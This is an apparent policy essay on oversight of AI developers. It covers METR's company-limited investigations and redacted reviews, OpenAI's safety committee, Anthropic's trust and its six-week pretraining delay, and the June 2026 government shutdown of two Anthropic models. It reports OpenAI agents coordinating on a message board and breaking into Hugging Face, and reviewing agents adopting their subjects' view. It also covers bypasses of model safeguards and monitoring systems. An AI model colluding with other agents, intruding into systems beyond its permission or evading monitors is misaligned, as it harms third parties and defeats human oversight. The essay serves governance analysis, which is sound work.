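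Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, are unusually open about the limits of their investigation. OpenAI limited them to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded earlier incidents in training and a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. They also agreed not to assess the company's safeguards, its internal investigation or its plans for preventing a repeat. They could therefore explain how the agents had cooperated, but couldn't judge whether OpenAI had fixed the problem.

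Within those limits, OpenAI was generous. It had planned a two-day visit but invited the investigators back twice after they pointed out gaps in their data. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. By the end they had about 1,300, including the agents' private reasoning. To check that the set was nearly complete, they picked 100 random messages from the board the agents had used to communicate and checked whether the transcripts included the agent that posted each one. They estimated that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board.

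Three investigators had six days, which was not enough time to read the transcripts. A transcript of a million tokens, the short pieces of text that models process, contains about 750,000 words and takes about 50 hours to read. Reading 1,300 transcripts of that length would take one person more than 30 years of full-time work, and many of these were several times longer.

The investigators had AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, although about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. The reviewing agents made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reviewing. The investigators saw no sign of lying but couldn't rule it out. A future investigator could use another developer's model if the company under investigation allowed it to read the company's data.

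The investigators couldn't question the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it, encrypted it and cut off its own researchers' access before the outside report came out on 26 August. The outside investigation informed OpenAI's own account of the incident, but Wijk and colleagues didn't see that account before publication and had no mandate to check it.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report by Wijk and colleagues, apart from its general scope and terms. It also limited the report to 30 direct quotations of the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. Wijk and colleagues say that only the removals they describe in the text mattered to their conclusions.

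They also acknowledge worrying that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of their drafting and editing decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. METR took no payment, although it used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models. It still has a reason to be gentle because it depends on companies for its next invitation, much as the auditors in Gujarat depended on factories for their next fee.

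### What Anthropic disclosed, and what it removed

In its reviews of Anthropic, METR examines how much AI is speeding up the research that produces better AI, which outsiders can hardly assess on their own. If the speed-up is large, developers and governments will have less time to find problems in each generation of models before the next one arrives.

In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report about automated research and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Much of the evidence came from a survey about the use of a model, and METR objected to the survey's small sample and to the coarseness and framing of its questions. By August the company had changed its threshold for automated research and its rules on redactions and reviews, according to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). The timing suggests that criticism may have helped,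 but companies revise these policies for many reasons.

The August report led to a new dispute. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was slightly below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from other figures in the private report that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

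The public sentence was consistent with 1.97, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean 1.3. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR could point this out only because it had access to both versions.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's Ajeya Cotra went further and wrote that the company seemed to have crossed it (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026).

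METR published this review on 5 November together with a longer study. Five days later Anthropic said, in an amended filing for its share sale, that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones, so it didn't concede METR's point about July. The review may well have prompted the statement, but companies can be liable for misleading investors in such a filing, and the risk of liability could have mattered just as much.

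The longer study shows a different weakness of advice. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a METR team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The team held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power and staff. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

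METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic, which could redact any non-public information, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers are left mainly with an index of test scores. It implies that progress was 1.9 times as fast, but other reasonable analyses give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Readers therefore can't tell from the public evidence whether progress sped up slightly or nearly tripled in speed, and they have to trust METR's judgement about what was removed.

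Anthropic's reason was that the missing details could help other developers go faster. This is a serious concern, since faster AI research would worsen the problem METR was studying. Withholding the details would also help Anthropic keep its lead, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive contributed.

This kind of secrecy harms an advisory body more than it would a veto body. The FDA can read a company's trade secrets, keep them confidential and still refuse a drug. METR can only persuade people, and it can't show them its best evidence. One solution is to let somebody with power read the full version. Mowshowitz supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

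### Repairs are easier to win than delays

The best-documented effects of outside testing are repairs to safeguards. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with another technique could take control of a session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. UK AISI had also sent the company more than a dozen reports of ways around its safeguards against biological misuse.

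Anthropic described a larger change that month. It restructured its safeguards, rather than just blocking individual examples, after the two government institutes found a general method of encoding harmful exchanges so that its filters missed them. In 2026 METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system that monitors AI agents inside OpenAI, and found several weaknesses. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says it has repaired those that affected its working systems, but METR hasn't verified this.

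All these findings were specific, and a developer could test a repair and keep its launch date. Following advice to wait two months costs far more, and the evidence for it is usually less definite. In the formal models, a company ignores a warning if it bears most of the cost of a delay and only a small share of the harm. The record fits that prediction but doesn't prove it. Testers may have persuaded a company to postpone a release without either side announcing it, and companies may have fixed some problems early because they knew testers were coming.

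Even for repairs, outsiders rely on the company's description of what it did. A tester who finds a flaw should have the right to test again after the repair, because otherwise outsiders know only that the company received the advice, not whether the repair worked.

### Access that a company can take back

Companies might share less with a tester who could block their products. OpenAI let outsiders read its agents' private reasoning within weeks of an embarrassing incident, and Anthropic gave METR internal forecasts and unreleased test scores. Both companies would probably have volunteered less to an agency that could use the material to refuse a licence. The outsiders who examined OpenAI's agents published their findings about six weeks after the incident, while the NTSB often takes a year or more to finish a major investigation.

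But the terms have varied from one study to the next:

| Work | What METR could see | What the company could remove |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face investigation, August 2026 | About 1,300 transcripts and other records | Any non-public information except the general scope and terms |
| Review of Anthropic's section on misalignment, October 2026 | One internal risk report | Any part, or the whole review |
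| Study of Anthropic's research, November 2026 | Internal data and about 15 interviews | Any non-public information |

The formal terms were a poor guide to how much the company removed. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) says that Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the October review, yet it made no redactions, and METR changed only minor wording and some of its methods in response to feedback. In November, METR saw far more, but most of the best evidence was not made public. Deeper access means a tester sees more confidential information, so it can improve the tester's judgement without giving readers much more to check.

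Anthropic announced better terms on 15 October, after METR had taken on the October review, but the November study still let the company redact any non-public information. In the announcement, *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic said it had begun giving a METR team the kind of access its employees have. The team has six people (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic gave up its veto over publication and limited redactions to narrow categories it defines in advance, such as customer data and the design of its models. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified (Сизов, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, 2026).

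Anthropic compares this with the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. The comparison omits the most important difference, which is that a bank examiner works for an agency that can give the bank orders, and the bank can't remove the examiner. SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, is too close to the company socially, and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. METR itself says that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. One member of the November team had also received a job offer from Anthropic but declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review the work.

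The objection about authority is stronger than the one about friendships, because good disclosure and outside review can at least reduce the problem with friendships. During the November study, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached a conclusion. Nothing in the arrangement could make the company continue, so METR could only tell the public.

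That still offers some protection, because a company that expelled its evaluators would attract suspicion, especially after promising them access, and METR's right to disclose redactions makes quiet censorship harder. But the protection is weakest when the findings are most damaging, because the company might then prefer being suspected to having the problem proven. METR acknowledged in 2025 that its methods at the time wouldn't withstand a developer that tried to game the review.

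A law could let AI investigators get access without depending on companies' goodwill. Once an incident passed a defined level of severity, they would have a right to information like the one the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board has, and they could choose the dates and questions themselves. The nuclear board's recent disputes show that the law would also need a penalty for refusing. Companies would probably be less open in conversation than OpenAI was in August, but investigators could demand the records OpenAI placed out of scope, from before and after the attack on Hugging Face.

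## Boards and committees inside AI companies

Directors and committees inside an AI company have closer access to its unreleased models than outside testers do, and some have formal power to delay a launch or dismiss the chief executive. But they often depend on, or work alongside, the people they would have to refuse.

### Ethics boards

Schuett and colleagues set out five choices for a company that wants an AI ethics board: the board's responsibilities, its legal form, its members, how it makes decisions (including whether they bind the company) and its resources. The board might advise the directors, oversee releases, help assess risks, review how the company manages risk, interpret the company's ethical principles or hear from whistleblowers.

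A board can fail because of who is appointed to it. In March 2019 Google announced an outside council to advise it on AI. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, the president of a conservative think tank, because of her views on transgender people and immigrants. Google closed the council about a week after announcing it.

Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, had an AI ethics board for three years. In 2022 it announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting the board, and nine of the eleven members resigned. Axon then paused the project. Advisers can sometimes stop a project by resigning publicly, but after they leave they can't do it again.

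Google DeepMind's Institutional Review Committee oversees the company's human rights policy. Schuett and colleagues report that it played a key role in the release of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. The company's safety framework also names internal councils that review its plans when a model nears a danger threshold. Google has published little about how these bodies reach decisions, so it is hard to tell whether they can block a release or only advise on it.

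### OpenAI's board dismisses Sam Altman

In 2023 a non-profit board controlled OpenAI, and investors had no vote on who ran the company. On 17 November the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The board had the legal authority to do this without anyone else's consent.

Altman's dismissal lasted five days. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, offered jobs to Altman and to any employee who followed him. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Many also hoped to sell shares in a planned deal that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put that deal at risk. Altman returned, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

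Altman's dismissal was a good test of the board's formal power, but it is weak evidence of how a safety veto would work. A law firm's review concluded in March 2024 that the dismissal didn't arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. The board explained almost nothing at the time, and employees might have reacted differently if it had documented a danger.

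OpenAI's board could dismiss Altman, but it couldn't make anyone work for his replacement. Delaying a single release affects employees much less, because they keep their jobs, their boss and their shares and only have to wait. A narrow veto might therefore survive opposition strong enough to reverse the dismissal of a popular chief executive.

### OpenAI's safety committee

OpenAI (2024) announced in May 2024 that its directors had set up a Safety and Security Committee to make recommendations to the full board. Sam Altman, the chief executive, was one of its first members, so he was helping to advise the board on his own plans. He left the committee that September, and Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor, became its chair. Fortune (2024) reported that the committee also gained the authority to delay a launch until the company dealt with safety concerns.

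This authority got legal backing in 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions before agreeing not to object. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), the corporation's directors must put the mission ahead of shareholders' interests in safety and security decisions, and the non-profit can halt a model's release. The safety committee is now part of the non-profit.

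Kolter declined to tell reporters whether the committee had ever halted a release, because its proceedings are confidential (Fortune, 2025). In May 2026 he had to testify in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. He said the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and that its requests for more information had also held up other models. The testimony appears in an update by Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of lawyers and AI policy advocates who criticised the restructuring.

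These delays are the best evidence that a committee inside a frontier developer can hold back a model. But Kolter said nobody had pushed back, so the delays don't show what would happen if Altman objected. OpenAI hasn't said which models the committee delayed, for how long or why.

The committee is also poorly equipped to find problems by itself. Its members work part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee has its own staff. In November 2025, three of its four members also sat on the board of the corporation they oversee. If the committee decides by majority, Kolter needs two of those three to agree before he can block anything. OpenAI had until late October 2026 to name a second director who sits only on the non-profit's board, and it hadn't done so by September. Two directors who joined both boards in July run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

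In the weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, employees made several decisions that a safety committee might have wanted to review. On 27 June they linked suspicious activity to a hacking test but advised that there was no need to stop it. After the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company patched it and resumed hacking tests three days later. Not For Private Gain couldn't establish whether anyone told the committee about any of this.

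It is also unclear whether the committee could have stopped the tests, because OpenAI hasn't published the contract that defines the committee's rights. If those rights cover only releases, the committee can't stop tests that happen before a release, the same gap that American drug law had before 1962.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic gives outsiders power over who sits on its board rather than over individual releases. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust has seats for five trustees, who have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic said in 2023 that it planned to let the trustees elect a growing share of its directors, and eventually a majority. According to Anthropic, directors chosen by the trust became a majority in April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined the board.

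*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains that a holding company owned by the seven co-founders has a special share with 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else, including the election of every director the trust doesn't choose. The arrangement protects safety decisions from impatient investors but not from the founders.

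Accounts differ on whether the trust can block anything itself. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translated Wall Street Journal article, says the trust can block important decisions under terms the company hasn't disclosed. Anthropic's 2023 description mentions only a right to notice of actions that could significantly alter the company. According to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026), the filing for Anthropic's share sale says the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy.

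To stop a release that managers wanted, the trustees would therefore probably have to persuade the directors they had chosen, or replace them with directors who would overrule the managers. This could easily take weeks, and only a few days passed between UK AISI's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra and its launch.

A vacancy on the board can also leave the trust's appointees without a majority. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) counted seven seats in early October 2026. The trust was entitled to fill four, but one of those was vacant. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the president, held two more, and investors had chosen the seventh director. If the trust's three directors had voted to halt a project and the other three had disagreed, Dario Amodei could have broken the tie.

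The trust has also lost some of its expertise in AI. The first trustees included Paul Christiano, who founded an AI alignment research centre. By late October 2026 the four trustees were a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former chair of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and concludes from the filing that the founders and employees can together overrule it.

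Anthropic has said since 2023 that large enough majorities of stockholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The company called the trust an experiment, so wanting a way to correct it is reasonable. But if Mowshowitz is right, the people who hold this power are the ones the trust is supposed to oversee.

Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, made up of Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Daniela Amodei sits on the committee for nominations and corporate governance. Stock exchange rules normally require independent directors in that role, but Anthropic is exempt because the trust controls its board.

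### Written promises to stop

A company can also commit in advance to stop when a model crosses a threshold. Anthropic's 2023 safety policy committed it to pause training if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 the company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. So when it said in November that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, it was no longer committed to pausing if its safeguards were inadequate.

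OpenAI's Preparedness Framework was also weak where it mattered most, at the "Critical" level. It calls for stopping further development once a model reaches that level, and for adding suitable safeguards to the framework before then. The company paused some training and testing as its Astra model approached the level. According to Not For Private Gain, it then restarted its largest training run on 28 August, although the framework still listed no safeguards for critical models. OpenAI had said ten days earlier that it would adopt new safeguards and update the document.

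Both decisions may have been sensible, since a rule written years earlier can turn out to be wrong. But each company could change its own rule, or fall behind on it, when compliance became expensive. A threshold would restrain managers more if they needed someone else's consent to change it. OpenAI could give its safety committee the power to approve or reject changes, and Anthropic could give that power to the trust.

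### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, though no rule required it to. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gave better security for the model's weights and better alignment as the main reasons, in a passage quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Amodei said no safety or security incident had caused the delay. He argued that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, but that the industry has to slow down enough to develop AI safely.

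Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its filters against misuse, and had limited its own staff's use of one model while it strengthened monitoring. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company was moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work, on top of dozens it had already moved.

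The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). At that rate, a developer has to delay pretraining for two or three weeks to postpone those capabilities by one day. The effect is small because the rest of Anthropic's research continues.

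Waiting before using a new model for research would do more, because it slows the research itself. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model to improve later ones, and Amodei wants a law that would require perhaps 60 to 90 days. The group's median estimates are:

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
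|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

These figures are very uncertain, and they assume that developers keep the waits in place throughout a period of rapid progress. They also measure only time. If six weeks of security work stopped someone from stealing a dangerous model, the benefit could be large even if the work barely delayed the next model.

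Amodei calls six weeks very substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead would lose nearly half of it in that time. Investors didn't seem to mind, since Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had finished pretraining one generation of models and would have spent the six weeks on later stages of training anyway. Outsiders can't rule this out, but the METR team inside Anthropic might be able to check.

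### Is Anthropic's caution enough?

The Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, had organised a statement on 18 November calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accusing it of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the company's February decision to drop its commitments to pause. The delay announced 12 days after the statement addresses part of this criticism, but it doesn't restore those commitments.

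Amodei's defence is that a leading company can pull others toward safer practices, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in that practice. He also argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He concedes that being ahead accelerates the whole field.

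Much of the disagreement is about whether rivals copy Anthropic's caution more than they try to match its capabilities. Amodei's recruiting story is evidence that rivals copy some practices, but those may be the ones that are easy to adopt. A better test would be whether OpenAI or Google delays a training run without an incident to prompt it.

### A pause the leader wants

Amodei supported Anthropic's delay, so it doesn't show that anyone in the company can overrule him. He has said it could last longer if safety work falls short. A month earlier, Mowshowitz had read Anthropic's filing to mean that the company wouldn't slow down by itself. The company then slowed down by itself for six weeks, which suggests that its pace depends heavily on its leaders' judgement at the time. Amodei wants the government to be able to block dangerous training and releases, so he doesn't think companies' voluntary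 choices are enough.

Anthropic's co-founders are the people best placed to stop a model quickly, but they also have the most to lose. Each owns about 240 million shares. At a share price of $100, a 7% fall would cost each of them about $1.7 billion on paper, although they have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Trustees would lose nothing, but they have to rely on others to tell them what is happening in the company, while the founders know this from being there every day.

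An internal committee can do things that an outside body can't. If an engineer reports a problem in the morning, the committee can postpone a launch that afternoon without a court order or an argument about trade secrets. OpenAI's committee obtained at least two delays, and it is hard to find one that outside testers obtained. The committee loses this advantage if nobody passes the warning on, as happened before the *Challenger* launch.

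A committee with its own staff could look for problems instead of waiting to hear about them. Its members could also publish each use of their veto after a few months, once the commercial details mattered less. Neither change would help much if managers ignored a veto. OpenAI's committee has some protection against that, because two state attorneys general negotiated its powers and the company's leaders have to meet regularly with those officials. The agreements also let the attorney general hire experts at the non-profit's expense.

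## The June 2026 shutdown of two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026, the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models that the company wanted to keep selling. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an order on AI security in which he explicitly declined to create a licensing system. The government had a harder task than OpenAI's safety committee, because nobody at OpenAI objected when the committee asked for delays.

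### Voluntary review, for hacking only

Officials had argued for weeks over how strict and compulsory the government's testing of new models should be, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). One draft gave the government up to 90 days to test a model, but Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, gives it up to 30.

The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave agencies 60 days to devise a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then volunteer to show such a model to the government before giving it to other trusted partners, whom officials would help choose. A model that could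 help design a biological weapon, or was dangerous in some other way, wouldn't count unless it was also good at hacking. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that other gaps could open if major developers declined to take part or if the review was too short to find the risks.

The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The section therefore creates no new power to license models, but another clause preserves every power that agencies already have by law, including the Commerce Department's power to control exports.

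### From release to shutdown in three days

Relations between Anthropic and the security agencies were tense before the release. In April the company had given its first Mythos model, which was unusually good at hacking, to 12 American companies so they could find and fix flaws in their own software. Officials later approved Anthropic's list of 111 more organisations, many of them abroad. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that Anthropic then added about 50 others, including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a telecoms company's access when the government asked. According to the Post, the NSA was already pushing for emergency export controls before the next models came out.

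Anthropic released the two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the public and had safeguards against misuse for hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work.

Researchers at Amazon soon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem to White House officials during a call about something else. They suggested he tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did that day. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had little obvious reason to want the model banned. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, says it is unclear whether the government had asked Amazon to test Fable 5.

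According to *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026), the White House asked the NSA to review the finding, and the agency replied that the model's guardrails could indeed be removed. On Friday 12 June, officials urged Dario Amodei to withdraw the model voluntarily. *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) reports that he asked for more time and information but made no commitment, and that Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision". A source close to Anthropic says the company had 90 minutes to act.

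Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 that afternoon. According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report, it required Anthropic "until further notice" to get a licence before providing either model to any foreign person anywhere, or face criminal and civil penalties. The restrictions applied to foreigners living in the United States and even to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick didn't explain why they were necessary. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone.

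### How the models came back

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday the talks had stalled. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives sent Lutnick 12 questions. In their letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5"* (2026), they asked what evidence the department had, whether other models could do the same things, what would persuade it to lift the controls and who in the administration would decide. Developers would normally learn most of this from a published rule.

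Lutnick partly relented on 26 June. He let organisations on an approved list use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. As Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports, he reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and kept the controls on Fable 5. The model with fewer safeguards came back first, but the government knew who would be using it. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and the public got Fable 5 back the next day.

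By then Anthropic had trained a new filter. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the filter blocks, more than 99% of the time, the technique that Amazon found, but also stops harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside the testers, and computing power for the testers' research. An advisory body could have asked for the same things in May, but Anthropic would have been under much less pressure to agree.

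### Two accounts of the danger

The administration's account comes mainly from unnamed officials and David Sacks, a White House adviser. FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* and IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* both quote officials at length. Anthropic published its account on the night of the shutdown, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, and added test results when the models returned.

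| Question | Administration | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| How serious was the bypass? | It opened up the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model | It was narrow and gave no abilities specific to Mythos |
| What was the evidence? | Amazon's findings, which the NSA had checked | The government gave only verbal evidence before the shutdown |
| Did Anthropic refuse to fix it? | Yes, Amodei said it wasn't a serious risk | No, and officials gave no details in their first call |
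| Why use export controls? | As a last resort, after "begging them for hours to work with us" | Probably because of a misunderstanding |

Anthropic's best evidence is a comparison with weaker models. Amazon's researchers had used the bypass to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic found that three less capable models, including China's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. If Anthropic is right, foreigners who were denied access to Fable 5 could still get those particular results from other models.

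But the comparison covers only what Amazon's researchers got out of the model. Even if that output was minor, they had still bypassed the safeguards, and the NSA's reported view was about the bypass. Whether it could have produced something much worse is a technical question that the public has no way to settle. Six weeks later, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) noted that the technical details were still unclear, as was whether any third party had confirmed Amazon's claims.

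CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, could have helped here. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is Anthropic's summary of a regulator's opinion, so it deserves some caution. CAISI may also have reached that opinion only after the shutdown. Even strong safeguards can have a serious weakness.

Still, it is hard to reconcile with what Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. When a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that was a job for another part of the department and named CAISI. If CAISI did assess the model before 12 June, a published summary would have shown whether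 the order followed its advice.

Officials may also have had a motive they didn't disclose to Anthropic. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* connects the order to fears that China could use the model or copy it. The outlet also reported that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the bypass, though Nolan notes that it was unclear what evidence there was. Anthropic said the White House never raised Chinese access with it.

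### The suspicion of retaliation

The Pentagon had wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic asked for exceptions covering autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In March the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, making it the first American business to receive that label. The Pentagon's research chief also publicly called Amodei "a liar". Sacks, who had accused Anthropic of using fear to capture its regulators, denied that the June order had anything to do with the Pentagon dispute.

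The way officials treated OpenAI gives some support to both sides. Two weeks after the order, they asked OpenAI to restrict its new model, GPT-5.6, which suggests they were worried about powerful hacking models in general. But they made that request before OpenAI's launch, whereas Anthropic got an order with penalties three days after launching. The administration would say Anthropic had its chance to cooperate on the Friday afternoon. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy for the Trump administration, said he couldn't tell whether the order was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery".

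Courts have disagreed about the Pentagon's label. A judge in California ruled in August that it was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). In September, a divided appeals court in Washington found that the Pentagon was justified in citing national security to exclude Anthropic's models (Law360, *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*). Neither case was about the export controls, so even if the August judge was right about the Pentagon, the Commerce Department could have had a good reason of its own in June.

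Failing to give reasons is a problem even when a regulator isn't acting out of spite. Because Lutnick gave none, people who already distrusted the administration assumed the worst, and he had no way to prove them wrong. Publishing his reasons would have protected both the government and Anthropic.

### Is using a hosted model an export?

Export controls traditionally cover things that leave the country. American rules also treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export". A Fable 5 user sends a question to Anthropic's computers and gets an answer back. The model's weights never leave those computers, so it isn't obvious that Anthropic has exported or released anything.

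Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the government's probable reading "a considerable stretch". The department has previously said that potential access to a technology doesn't count as releasing it, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. The rules on deemed exports also exempt object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though a determined engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

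The government could reply that AI is different because of distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has complained that Chinese companies do this. The essay argues that distillation resembles reconstructing a program from its object code, which is slow and imperfect, and that the rules don't treat the possibility of such reconstruction as an export. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested instead that single answers might count as controlled technology if they contain information needed to make controlled items. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models and didn't mention particular answers.

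The letter also relied on a rule about military intelligence users from a specified group of countries, including Russia and China. But the letter covered every foreigner, so people with no connection to military intelligence lost access too. LawAI's Charlie Bullock told Herrera and Nolan that the order was "on very shaky legal ground".

Anthropic obeyed the order and negotiated. The first legal challenge came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, which had built its platform on Fable 5. On 23 June, Legion asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, claiming "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm (The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026)). It dropped the case after access returned, according to its law firm, Spencer Fane (*Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*).

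No court decided whether the order was lawful, and the government could issue another one on the same basis. Courts may often be too slow to override a short block. Legion took 11 days to file its case, and the controls ended a week later. A law could let a judge review an emergency order within days, or allow a case to continue after the order ends.

### GPT-5.6 gets a limited preview

OpenAI had planned an ordinary public launch for GPT-5.6. Two White House offices asked it to start with a small group of partners. Axios describes this as the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its release. Lutnick also spoke to Sam Altman and wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model, according to a source.

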